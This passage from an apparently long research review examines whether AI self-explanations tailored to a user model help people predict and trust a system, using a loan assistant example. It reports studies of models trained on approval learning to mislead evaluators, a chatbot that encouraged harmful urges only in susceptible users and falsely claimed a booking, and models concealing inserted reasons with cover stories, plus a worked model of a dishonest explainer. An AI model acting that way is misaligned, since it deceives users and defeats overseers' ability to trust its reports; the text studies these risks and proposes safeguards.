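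People did worst when an "if" clause changed the conditions. They were right 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. In one example, GPT-4's answer is that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up question is whether they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4's explanation includes both the Oscars' shape, which the modification would fix, and the damage they would suffer, which it wouldn't, so a reader can't tell how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. The rejected applicant will ask this kind of question, because she wants to know what would happen if her circumstances were different.

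The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give lunches to eligible students, and a participant used that to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch at school. In other cases, a plausible detail misled participants. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of an explanation that persuades readers without helping them predict what the model will do.

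### Confidence without accuracy

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, while accuracy rose only from 61 to 63 per cent. If 1 means a 50 per cent chance of being right, 5 means certainty, and the steps between are equal, then confidence rose from about 78 to about 92 per cent.

The *Brier score* combines accuracy and confidence in one number. For each prediction, take the stated probability of being right, subtract 1 if the prediction was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better, and someone who always says "50 per cent" scores 0.25. If every participant had the average confidence on every question, the scores would be:

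- without explanations: 0.614 × (0.78 − 1)² + 0.386 × 0.78² ≈ 0.26
- with explanations: 0.634 × (0.92 − 1)² + 0.366 × 0.92² ≈ 0.31

On these assumptions, the explanations made people slightly more accurate but worse at judging what they knew. The real scores could be better if people were more confident on the questions they got right. But an officer whose accuracy and confidence changed in this way would predict the assistant's ratings about as well as before and check them less often.

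The explanations may not have caused all of the change. The same people saw the same questions twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and no comparison group saw them twice without it. A second look could improve a guess and make it feel more familiar, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of repetition. The guidelines also gave anyone who took them literally good reason to feel more confident, because they described the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question" when it was about the first question.

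Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar gap in a different task, and separated the stages more finely. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when people saw the answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5), but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The task did not involve predicting a model, and there was again no comparison group that took a third look without an explanation. Still, both experiments show confidence rising after an explanation with little or no gain in accuracy.

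### Simulated users

Hong and Roth also gave the same prediction task to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, which helps test Kim and colleagues' suggestion that such models could stand in for people.

Explanations seemed to help the models far more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with two for the participants. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose. For example, when GPT-4.1 was given GPT-4's justifications for the follow-ups that GPT-4 wrote, its overall accuracy rose from 62.2 to 80.7 per cent, mostly because it attempted 91.0 per cent of the questions instead of 74.5. On the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 83.5 to 88.6 per cent.

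Explanations also made the models less likely to repeat GPT-4's first answer as their prediction, especially when that answer was wrong. Hong and Roth count this as a correction, but it isn't always one, because the models have to predict GPT-4's next answer, and GPT-4 may well repeat its mistake.

The models were also poor guides to what people would predict. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the participants on 60.1 per cent of questions without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them. GPT-4.1's agreement averaged about 57 per cent across question types, with or without explanations, so the more capable model was no better a guide. With explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement ranged from 82 per cent on questions with added facts to 30 per cent on those with changed conditions.

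Agreement of 60 per cent is even less impressive than it sounds. On a yes/no question, two predictors agree if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person is right 61 per cent of the time, a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on

0.61 × 0.80 + 0.39 × 0.20 = 0.57,

or 57 per cent of questions. The observed agreement is therefore about what one would expect from a model that knows nothing about how people go wrong.

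A simulated user can still help screen explanations. If a capable model can't predict the assistant any better after reading an explanation, the explanation may contain little useful information. But a simulated user that does predict better may be using information that people would miss, and its agreement with people doesn't show whether they would become overconfident. Newer models might imitate people more closely, especially if researchers train them on human mistakes. Before relying on such a model, a bank would have to show that it closely imitates real loan officers on the kind of question the bank wanted to study.

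### When explanations lead people to accept errors

Predicting a system is different from trusting it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to act on what the system says. One can change without the other. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links the claims in a model's answers about scholarly papers to evidence. People trusted the model less when they used the interface (p = 0.015), but their reliance on the model did not change significantly (p = 0.313). If the officer says in a survey that he has become more sceptical of the assistant, the bank should still count how often he overrides it.

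Research on this began before people could chat with AI systems. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree more with AI recommendations whether or not the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) also studied reliance, as part of a more hopeful line of research. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites both studies for the use of explanations to match people's reliance on a system to how reliable it is. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, later work suggests that the value of an explanation depends on how much effort it takes to use. An explanation can expose an error if it makes the answer easy to check, but people will be tempted to skip the checking if the explanation takes as much work as the original problem.

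Experiments with language models have reproduced the earlier problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from an imaginary model called Theta. They varied whether the answers were right, included supporting details and linked to sources. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which is a problem for agentic interpretability because it depends on people continuing to ask. If the assistant's first explanation satisfies the officer, he may never ask the question that would have revealed his mistake.

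*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on people who couldn't easily check the answers. High-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had correctly solved problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

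| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

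Palod and colleagues' figures don't fit well with their conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces create false trust, and that only arguments for and against really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw no explanation. The full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the arguments for and against did. The one-sided explanation made people accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right ones much more.

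The study does tentatively support a narrower claim, that people accept the fewest wrong answers when given two-sided arguments. This matters most where errors do serious harm. But each condition included only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

People's opinions of an explanation did not reliably show where it came from. In 83.0 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments after seeing R1's answers. Sharma and colleagues (2024), whom Palod and colleagues cite, similarly found that people who saw responses one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with faithful ones.

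Expertise may not solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues (2023) in which experts' trust depended on whether an explanation matched what they already knew, while laypeople's trust depended on how accurately it represented the model. The officer has always considered short credit histories risky, so he may be quick to trust an explanation that mentions one.

### When explanations help people reject errors

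The clearest success comes from another study by Cohen and colleagues. They gave each of 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six answers were right and four wrong. They randomly assigned 20 people to each kind of support.

| What people saw | Agreed with right AI answers | Replaced wrong AI answers with the right one | Overall accuracy |
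|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who read the model's explanations were the only group to score higher than the AI's own 60 per cent. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

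Visual puzzles produced a different pattern. In a study with 100 people, those who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5 per cent among those who saw the probability of each option. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The contrast with the LSAT may arise because a logic question puts everything the reader needs on the page, which makes a bad argument relatively easy to catch, while a description of shapes in a grid is harder to compare with the picture. But the explanations also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, so the task may not explain the whole contrast.

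In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, links to sources also gave people something to check answers against. The links reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, though by less than explanations did. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, but the result shows that some people read closely enough to notice. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can increase trust even when they give a claim little support.

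A reader's prior knowledge also seems to matter. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged 64.0 per cent of answers correctly when shown arguments on both sides, and 47.4 per cent when shown none. When participants said they already knew the answer, they judged 61.5 per cent correctly with the arguments and 80.0 per cent without them. These groups are small and based on participants' own ratings. But if the pattern is real, an assistant could give only a rating to an officer who knows the type of loan well, and arguments for and against to one who knows it partly.

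All these experiments on reliance concern explanations of why an answer is right, not of why the system gave it. A faithful self-explanation could help the officer more than any argument for the rating. If the assistant truthfully told him that it had relied on the applicant's postcode, he would know to reject the rating without assessing her creditworthiness himself. Experiments with exam questions can't show how often self-explanations would help in this way.

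### An experiment that would isolate the user model

If an officer predicts the assistant better after a tailored explanation, the user model might have helped, but so might extra length, a friendlier tone or general facts about credit that any model could have supplied. To separate these causes, an experiment needs to vary who the explanation is for independently of which system wrote it.

In the loan example, it could run as follows:

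1. Each participant has a short conversation about lending, from which the researchers build a profile of what that person knows, wants and misunderstands.
2. The assistant rates a set of past applications without seeing any profile.
3. The assistant explains some of the ratings. A different model that gave the same ratings also explains them, using the same profiles.
4. Each participant reads explanations from one of the two systems, written for that participant, for someone else or for nobody in particular. A separate group reads none.
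5. Everyone predicts how the assistant rated new applications and states a probability for each prediction.
6. Everyone then sees further ratings, some of them wrong, and decides whether to accept or override each one.

The fifth step calculates the share of new cases in which the participant correctly predicts f, which is the proposal's measure, and a Brier score. The sixth measures whether trust is well placed, using the difference between the share of right ratings that people accept and the share of wrong ratings that they accept. Both steps come after the explanation and use new applications, so nobody benefits from seeing a case twice. The group without explanations shows what people can predict unaided.

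The most important comparison is between giving readers explanations written for them and giving them explanations written for someone else. Both are equally personal and can be equally long, so any difference in understanding or trust comes from the accuracy of the user model. But if an officer receives an explanation written for an applicant, the experiment only tests whether the assistant can tell officers from applicants, which it could do with one line in its instructions. A stricter test would swap explanations between two applicants with different misconceptions, one who thinks rent counts as credit history and one who thinks a person read her file.

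This design also largely avoids the problem of conversations taking different paths, because two people can read exactly the same text. To study live conversation, the researchers could let some participants question the assistant and then show the transcripts to others. If the questioners learned more than the readers, taking part in the conversation would have helped, though possibly only by keeping them more engaged.

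The human studies above cover only the bottom row of this design, and none of them covers it completely:

| Explanation written for | The system's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The actual reader | Not covered | Not covered |
| A different reader | Not covered | Not covered |
| Nobody in particular | Hong and Roth: prediction and confidence. Cohen and colleagues: reliance | Palod and colleagues: reliance |

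Mayne and colleagues compared the two columns of the bottom row on prediction, but their readers were language models. Asher and colleagues compared personalised with generic explanations for human readers, but the explanations were about equations about fences, not the system's behaviour.

The two questions would need very different numbers of people. Suppose each participant predicts 20 ratings and gets about 65 per cent right, and underlying ability has a standard deviation of 8 points. The researchers would then need about 110 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point benefit from tailoring at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanation beat a borrowed one by roughly one point of accuracy or less. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 5,600 people in total, even if the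 researchers pooled everyone who read each system's explanations.

A cheaper option would be to use applications for which the two explanations imply different ratings. If the assistant's explanation stresses credit history and the other model's stresses income, the test cases would include an applicant with a long history and a low income. The difference between the systems should then be much larger, but the result would no longer show how much a self-explanation helps with a typical application.

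## How a user model can serve manipulation

If the bank's assistant can tell that the applicant thinks her rent payments count as credit history, it can correct her. The same information could help it find a false reason that she would accept without argument. In both cases, it would choose its words for their effect on her. Teachers and advocates do that too, so a definition of manipulation has to distinguish it from their work.

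An explanation is *manipulative* if the system selects it to affect the user's beliefs or choices, and the effect depends on her not knowing why the system selected it. A teacher who picks an example to expose a student's mistake could say so, and the lesson would still work. The assistant could tell the applicant that the bank would like her to take out its credit-builder card, and then give its reasons. That is open persuasion, because she knows what the bank wants and can discount the advice.

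True statements are harder to classify. Under the points rule for new cards and low incomes, "Your income counted against you" was true, but it led the applicant to expect that a higher salary would change her rating. If the assistant chose the sentence because she would draw that conclusion, it was manipulative. The sentence would no longer mislead her once she learned why the assistant had mentioned her income instead of her new card. If the assistant had only misjudged which factor mattered most, it would have misled her just as badly, but by mistake.

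The definition also covers some cases in which the customer has no false belief about the rating. For example, an assistant might accurately tell her that she can appeal, but first praise her careful budgeting because flattered customers rarely appeal. The praise works only as long as she takes it for an ordinary compliment.

A system can meet this definition without having intentions if a rule or a training process favours an explanation because of its effect on the user. Researchers can rarely detect this from one transcript, but they can change the listener or the system's incentives, keep the facts the same, and see whether the explanation changes. A change would not prove manipulation, since it could be an accident of training, as Claude's lower confidence with well-known AI researchers appears to be.

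### The loan calculation with a dishonest goal

In the earlier loan calculation, the assistant wanted the listener to believe the true reason, a short credit history. Now suppose its goal is for the listener to believe that the reason was a low income, and that it can also say so falsely at a cost of 0.2, the same as for "thin file". With everything else unchanged, the speaker's rule becomes

probability of a statement ∝ exp(ln(listener's belief in "low income") − cost)

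A statement that reduces this belief to zero has no chance of selection.

| Listener and statement | Belief in "low income" | exp(ln(belief) − cost) | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer, "low income" (false) | 1 | 0.819 | 1 |
| Officer, "thin file" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Officer, plain sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant, "low income" (false) | 1 | 0.819 | 0.819 ÷ 1.092 = 0.75 |
| Applicant, "thin file" | 1/3 | 0.273 | 0.273 ÷ 1.092 = 0.25 |
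| Applicant, plain sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The officer always hears the falsehood, because the jargon would reveal the truth to him. The applicant hears it 75 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time she hears jargon that is true but means nothing to her. Her expected belief in the true reason falls from 1/3 before she asks to 0.25 × 1/3, or about 0.08, afterwards.

The dishonest assistant has the same user model as the honest one. It records what each listener would believe after each statement, and that the applicant doesn't understand "thin file". This gives the dishonest assistant a reason to use the phrase, whereas the honest one had a reason to avoid it.

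This assistant gains little from telling its listeners apart, because both believe the lie. The user model matters more when the penalty for lying is higher. If the penalty rises from 0.2 to 2, the applicant hears the false statement only 33 per cent of the time and "thin file" the other 67 per cent. The higher penalty makes the assistant more truthful but no more informative. No penalty would make it use the plain sentence, because a listener who understands the real reason no longer believes the false one.

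### What training on approval produces

No bank would deliberately give its assistant this goal, but training could produce something similar. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters can only reward an answer for seeming right to them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects explanations. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After the training, evaluators approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the output, depending on the task and the reward, but its correctness barely improved. With one of the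 two rewards used for the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent.

The trained models learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to run. The evaluators might have done better with more time, but a loan officer with a queue of applications is short of time too. The models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could learn only what misleads people in general.

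Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urges. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their urges, while it behaved properly with everyone else. It gave different advice in two conversations that differed only in the user's character traits.

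Suppose a lie gains one point of approval from a user who accepts it and loses three from a user who objects. Lying to everyone raises total approval only if more than three-quarters of users accept the lie. A system that can tell the two groups apart can raise total approval by lying only to users who would accept the lie, even if they are just 2 per cent of all users.

In another setting, the chatbot tried and failed to book a trip, and the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. When the researchers filtered conversations they judged harmful out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The loan assistant responded in much the same way to a higher penalty for lying.

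Williams and colleagues used language models in place of real users and instructed some of them to reward harmful replies. The experiment shows that models can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it does not measure how many there are. The models they trained were also small, though Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour when all the simulated users rewarded it.

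Later work with real people trained models to change minds rather than win approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average, and commercial ones about 0.6. Across the study, the training and prompting methods that increased persuasiveness also systematically reduced factual accuracy.

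Studies with real people provide good evidence that optimising for approval or persuasion can make a model more misleading, but the evidence that training makes a model single out susceptible users comes from simulations.

### Deceptive explanations compared with honest ones

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive-health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive explanation supported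 it with details of a national bus tour.

Deceptive explanations of headlines changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that ratings could move further in the deceptive direction. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it doesn't show that lies are inherently more convincing.

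The planned comparison is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to see a verdict alone or a verdict with an explanation. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a false explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

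People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected. Those who said they knew more about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. People were less likely to believe false headlines when the explanation had a visible gap in its logic. But checking the logic would not protect the applicant from the lie about her income, because low income is a logical reason to rate someone as high-risk. She could not tell from the explanation that it wasn't the reason in her case.

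Everyone in this experiment read the same explanation of a given statement, so the false explanations caused the added harm without being tailored to individual readers.

### What knowing the listener adds

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, set up short online debates with 820 people. Each person debated another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, its odds of increasing the person's agreement with it were 81.7 per cent higher than those of a human opponent without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, its odds were 21.3 per cent higher than those of the same human opponents, a difference that could easily be chance.

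The figures of 21.3 and 81.7 per cent both compare GPT-4 with human opponents, so the gap between them does not directly measure the effect of personalisation. Dividing one set of odds by the other (1.817 ÷ 1.213) suggests that personalisation raised GPT-4's odds by about 50 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, since the 81.7 per cent figure alone has a margin of error from 26.3 to 161.4.

The much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised and unpersonalised models. It involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers personalised models by adding information about the person to the model's instructions, training on personalised conversations, or using personal information to choose among candidate replies. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point.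 Telling the model to provide facts and evidence increased the shift in opinion from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

In one of these methods, the model received the participant's opinion and written reasons for it, which is close to the user model an explainer would want. It is like telling the loan assistant that the applicant thinks her rent should count. Even this added little, but the models without such information could still read what people wrote during the conversation and respond to it. The figure of 0.43 therefore measures what a ready-made profile adds to what a model picks up as it goes along.

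*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also found that the amount of information matters. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. That advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly a debater's message length and speed and compared it with debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

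The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. An assistant that knows nothing about its users could apparently still mislead many of them by giving a lot of plausible reasons.

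These results make it less likely that a detailed profile gives a system great power over the average person's political views, but they are less reassuring about self-explanations. People come to a debate about taxes or immigration with opinions and other sources of information, whereas the applicant has hardly any way to find out why the assistant gave her a high-risk rating. An average can also hide the kind of targeting Williams and colleagues found, where the user model mattered because it identified the few people who would reward a harmful reply.

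### Concealed reasons

A system can also mislead its user by hiding what shaped an answer. In the earlier experiments with hints, models often left the real influence out of their written reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the influence is in the written reasoning but the model may not tell the user about it.

Researchers asked three reasoning models to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Almost every answer included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a reason for leaving him out into the model's reasoning, as though the model had written it. The reason was either hateful (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans) or mild (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him. They did the same with 49 other lists.

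| Model | Still listed the item: hateful reason | Still listed the item: mild reason | Admitted the hateful reason | Admitted the mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasons usually changed the models' answers, but when asked why, the models often gave other reasons, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields. All three models admitted the mild reason far more often than the hateful one. Whether they disclosed a reason seems to have depended partly on how acceptable it would sound. The difference might reflect a general reluctance to produce hateful text rather than a prediction about a particular user.

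Some of the rates may also be artificially low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only when the item had disappeared from the list, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 answers. If they asked it every time, the models sometimes had no influence to admit, because the item was still on the list. This would matter most for DeepSeek-R1 with mild reasons, where the model still listed the item 43.6 per cent of the time. It would make little difference to the Qwen models' results with hateful reasons.

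In its reasoning in two example conversations, DeepSeek-R1 considered how the user would react. In one, it proposed mentioning Einstein's fame because this "subtly flatters the user's awareness while deflecting". In the other, it planned to concede that many people would include him. If this reasoning reflects how the model chose its replies, both replies fit the definition of manipulation, because each works only if the user doesn't know why the model chose it.

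But the researchers had written the hateful motive themselves, including a statement that leaving Einstein out was the model's "own decision". They also told the model that the user could not see its reasoning. A language model that continues a text about a secret grudge may write what a character with that grudge would think next. The examples show that DeepSeek-R1 can use a picture of its user to plan a cover story, but not how often a model would do so without being given a motive.

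### Nanda's reservation

Nanda, a co-author of the 2025 proposal, thinks research on agentic interpretability is worthwhile but hesitates to recommend its techniques as standard practice. He thinks it is clearly good for people to understand AI systems better. Giving the systems a better understanding of human psychology could be good for the same reasons, but it could also make them better at deceiving people, and he would want better solutions to deception first. He expects companies to build something like this anyway, which he thinks makes it more important to study how the techniques affect a model's ability and tendency to deceive.

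Evidence supports the expectation that developers will build user models anyway. Small models already form assumptions about their users without being asked, and the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues could identify, from a short description alone, which users would reward harmful advice. Abandoning agentic interpretability would not remove these abilities.

This is a good argument for studying the techniques but a weak one for adopting them, because a user model built for self-explanation has to cover what people believe about the assistant, which ordinary personalisation needs less. A system that was hiding something could use this information, such as the fact that the officer never checks its fraud warnings. Experiments on political persuasion don't measure how much that would help.

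Whether a better user model makes an AI system more deceptive depends largely on what its developers reward. An assistant rewarded for explanations that users like may get more reward by telling a user a comforting falsehood. An assistant rewarded when the user correctly predicts the ratings it later gives usually won't, because a false reason tends to make those predictions less accurate. So better user models need not produce more deception, but developers who also train on thumbs-up ratings would bring back the incentive to deceive.

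On this evidence, Nanda's caution about standard practice is reasonable. Researchers could also test the question he wants them to study. They could train two copies of a model to explain themselves, giving only one of them practice in modelling its users. They could then give both the same reason to hide a mistake, and compare how often each tries to hide it and how often real users fail to notice.

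## Safeguards for people who rely on tailored explanations

The loan officer and the applicant have no say in what the assistant's developers reward. They see only the finished assistant, and they can't tell whether a persuasive explanation is honest. The bank could show them what the assistant assumes about them, compare its explanations with evidence from inside the model, and keep a record for others to check.

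### Showing users what the system assumes

Many tutoring programs keep an estimate of what each student knows. Long before chatbots, some of these programs let the student see that estimate, for example as a bar for each skill. This is called an *open learner model*, and some versions also let the student dispute the estimate. If she thinks the estimate for fractions is too low, the program can give her a few problems and update it from her answers.

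Chen and colleagues tried something similar with a chatbot in 2024. A dashboard beside the chat showed the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that probes inferred from the chatbot's activations, with a confidence percentage for each. Users could also set an attribute to a different value, which steered the activations and produced a new answer.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard, 16 of them students or researchers. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using an ordinary chat window for one task, the dashboard for another, and the dashboard with its controls for the third. After six turns, the dashboard showed their age, gender and education correctly 78 per cent of the time on average.

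The dashboard could be informative even when it was wrong about the user, because a safeguard needs to show what the chatbot assumes. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. He also asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he lowered his socioeconomic status on the dashboard. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers in this way, and three got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

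These discoveries often reduced people's trust in the chatbot, which seems reasonable. But ten participants also linked their trust to how accurately the chatbot modelled them, which is a poor guide to whether its answers are right. An assistant that correctly infers that the applicant is tired and hates forms is better able to talk her out of an appeal. The study didn't test whether people accepted fewer wrong answers, so it can't show whether a dashboard reduces overreliance.

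Seven participants worried about their privacy, and five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred. Yet they rated their wish to see the user model at 6.11 out of 7 on average. One said that if the model was always there, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it. Another pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low".

A correction may also change more than the user intended. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot represents each attribute independently, but when Holmov and colleagues edited one attribute in a small model, its answers about other attributes often changed too. If the applicant corrects her income, the assistant may also revise its estimate of her education.

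The applicant can't correct a misconception she doesn't know she has. If the dashboard displays "Thinks rent counts as credit history", she will confirm that she thinks so, and if it adds "but it doesn't", it has already given her the explanation she needed. Displaying misconceptions is most useful when the assistant has wrongly attributed one to her.

### Which inferences people accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of inferences. Their software read the exported ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users and generated inferences about their identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Participants rated 215 of these inferences, half of which they chose themselves. The software picked the rest from those it judged most sensitive. ChatGPT itself may not make the same inferences.

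Participants' average comfort with the system's inferences was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Even among the 166 accurate inferences, participants thought 23 were not worth the system having. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. People often objected less to what the system inferred than to not understanding how it could have inferred it.

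The software made some mistakes by treating a user's task as information about the user. One participant had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the software listed acting as an interest. When someone pasted in a job description, it treated details from the description as facts about that person. Similarly, if an applicant asks the bank's assistant to explain her brother's refusal letter, the assistant could add his debts to her profile.

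Comfort also varied with who would use the inference and for what purpose. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. The survey paired each recipient with one purpose, so it can't show whether recipient or purpose mattered more.

Participants in a study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to correct false inferences, restrict the use of true ones, let temporary ones expire and approve any transfer to an outside company. The researchers recommend displaying the messages behind each inference, so that users can see where a mistake came from. They acknowledge that asking for approval every time could become too much work. The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and people who know less about it might find these controls harder to use.

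For the bank, the most useful restriction would be to keep the user model out of the rating. The applicant may be glad if the assistant takes her fear of money into account when explaining a refusal, but she would have good reason to object if that fear also made a refusal more likely. Keeping the user model out of the rating would also stop applicants from improving their ratings by pinning their income to "high" in the model.

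### Whether an informed user would approve

Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that personalised behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. The rule works well in the clearer loan cases. The applicant would endorse hearing a plain sentence instead of the term "thin file", but not praise that the assistant chose because flattered customers rarely appeal.

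Now suppose she has told the assistant that discouraging statistics make her give up. It explains her rating truthfully and tells her how to prepare for another application, but leaves out that the bank accepts only a third of people who reapply. Would she endorse the omission if she were fully informed? Telling her the figure to find out would do the harm the omission was meant to prevent. She might approve in advance, then say after a second refusal that she would have gone to another lender if she had known. The rule doesn't settle whether her earlier or later view should count.

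The assistant could avoid some of the difficulty by asking whether she wants to know how often people succeed, so that she can decide without hearing the number. But the assistant can't ask about every omission, and some questions would reveal the very information the user might not want to hear.

The rule also covers only the user. A fully informed loan officer might still endorse explanations that confirm his prejudice against young borrowers, since the borrowers would be the ones harmed. An explanation that affects other people needs a further test of whether it leads to fair decisions about them.

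### Reading what the model leaves out

A dashboard helps with false assumptions about the user, but not with false explanations of the rating. To catch those, the bank needs evidence other than the assistant's own account. *Predictive Concept Decoders*, from December 2025, describes one way to get such evidence from a model's activations.

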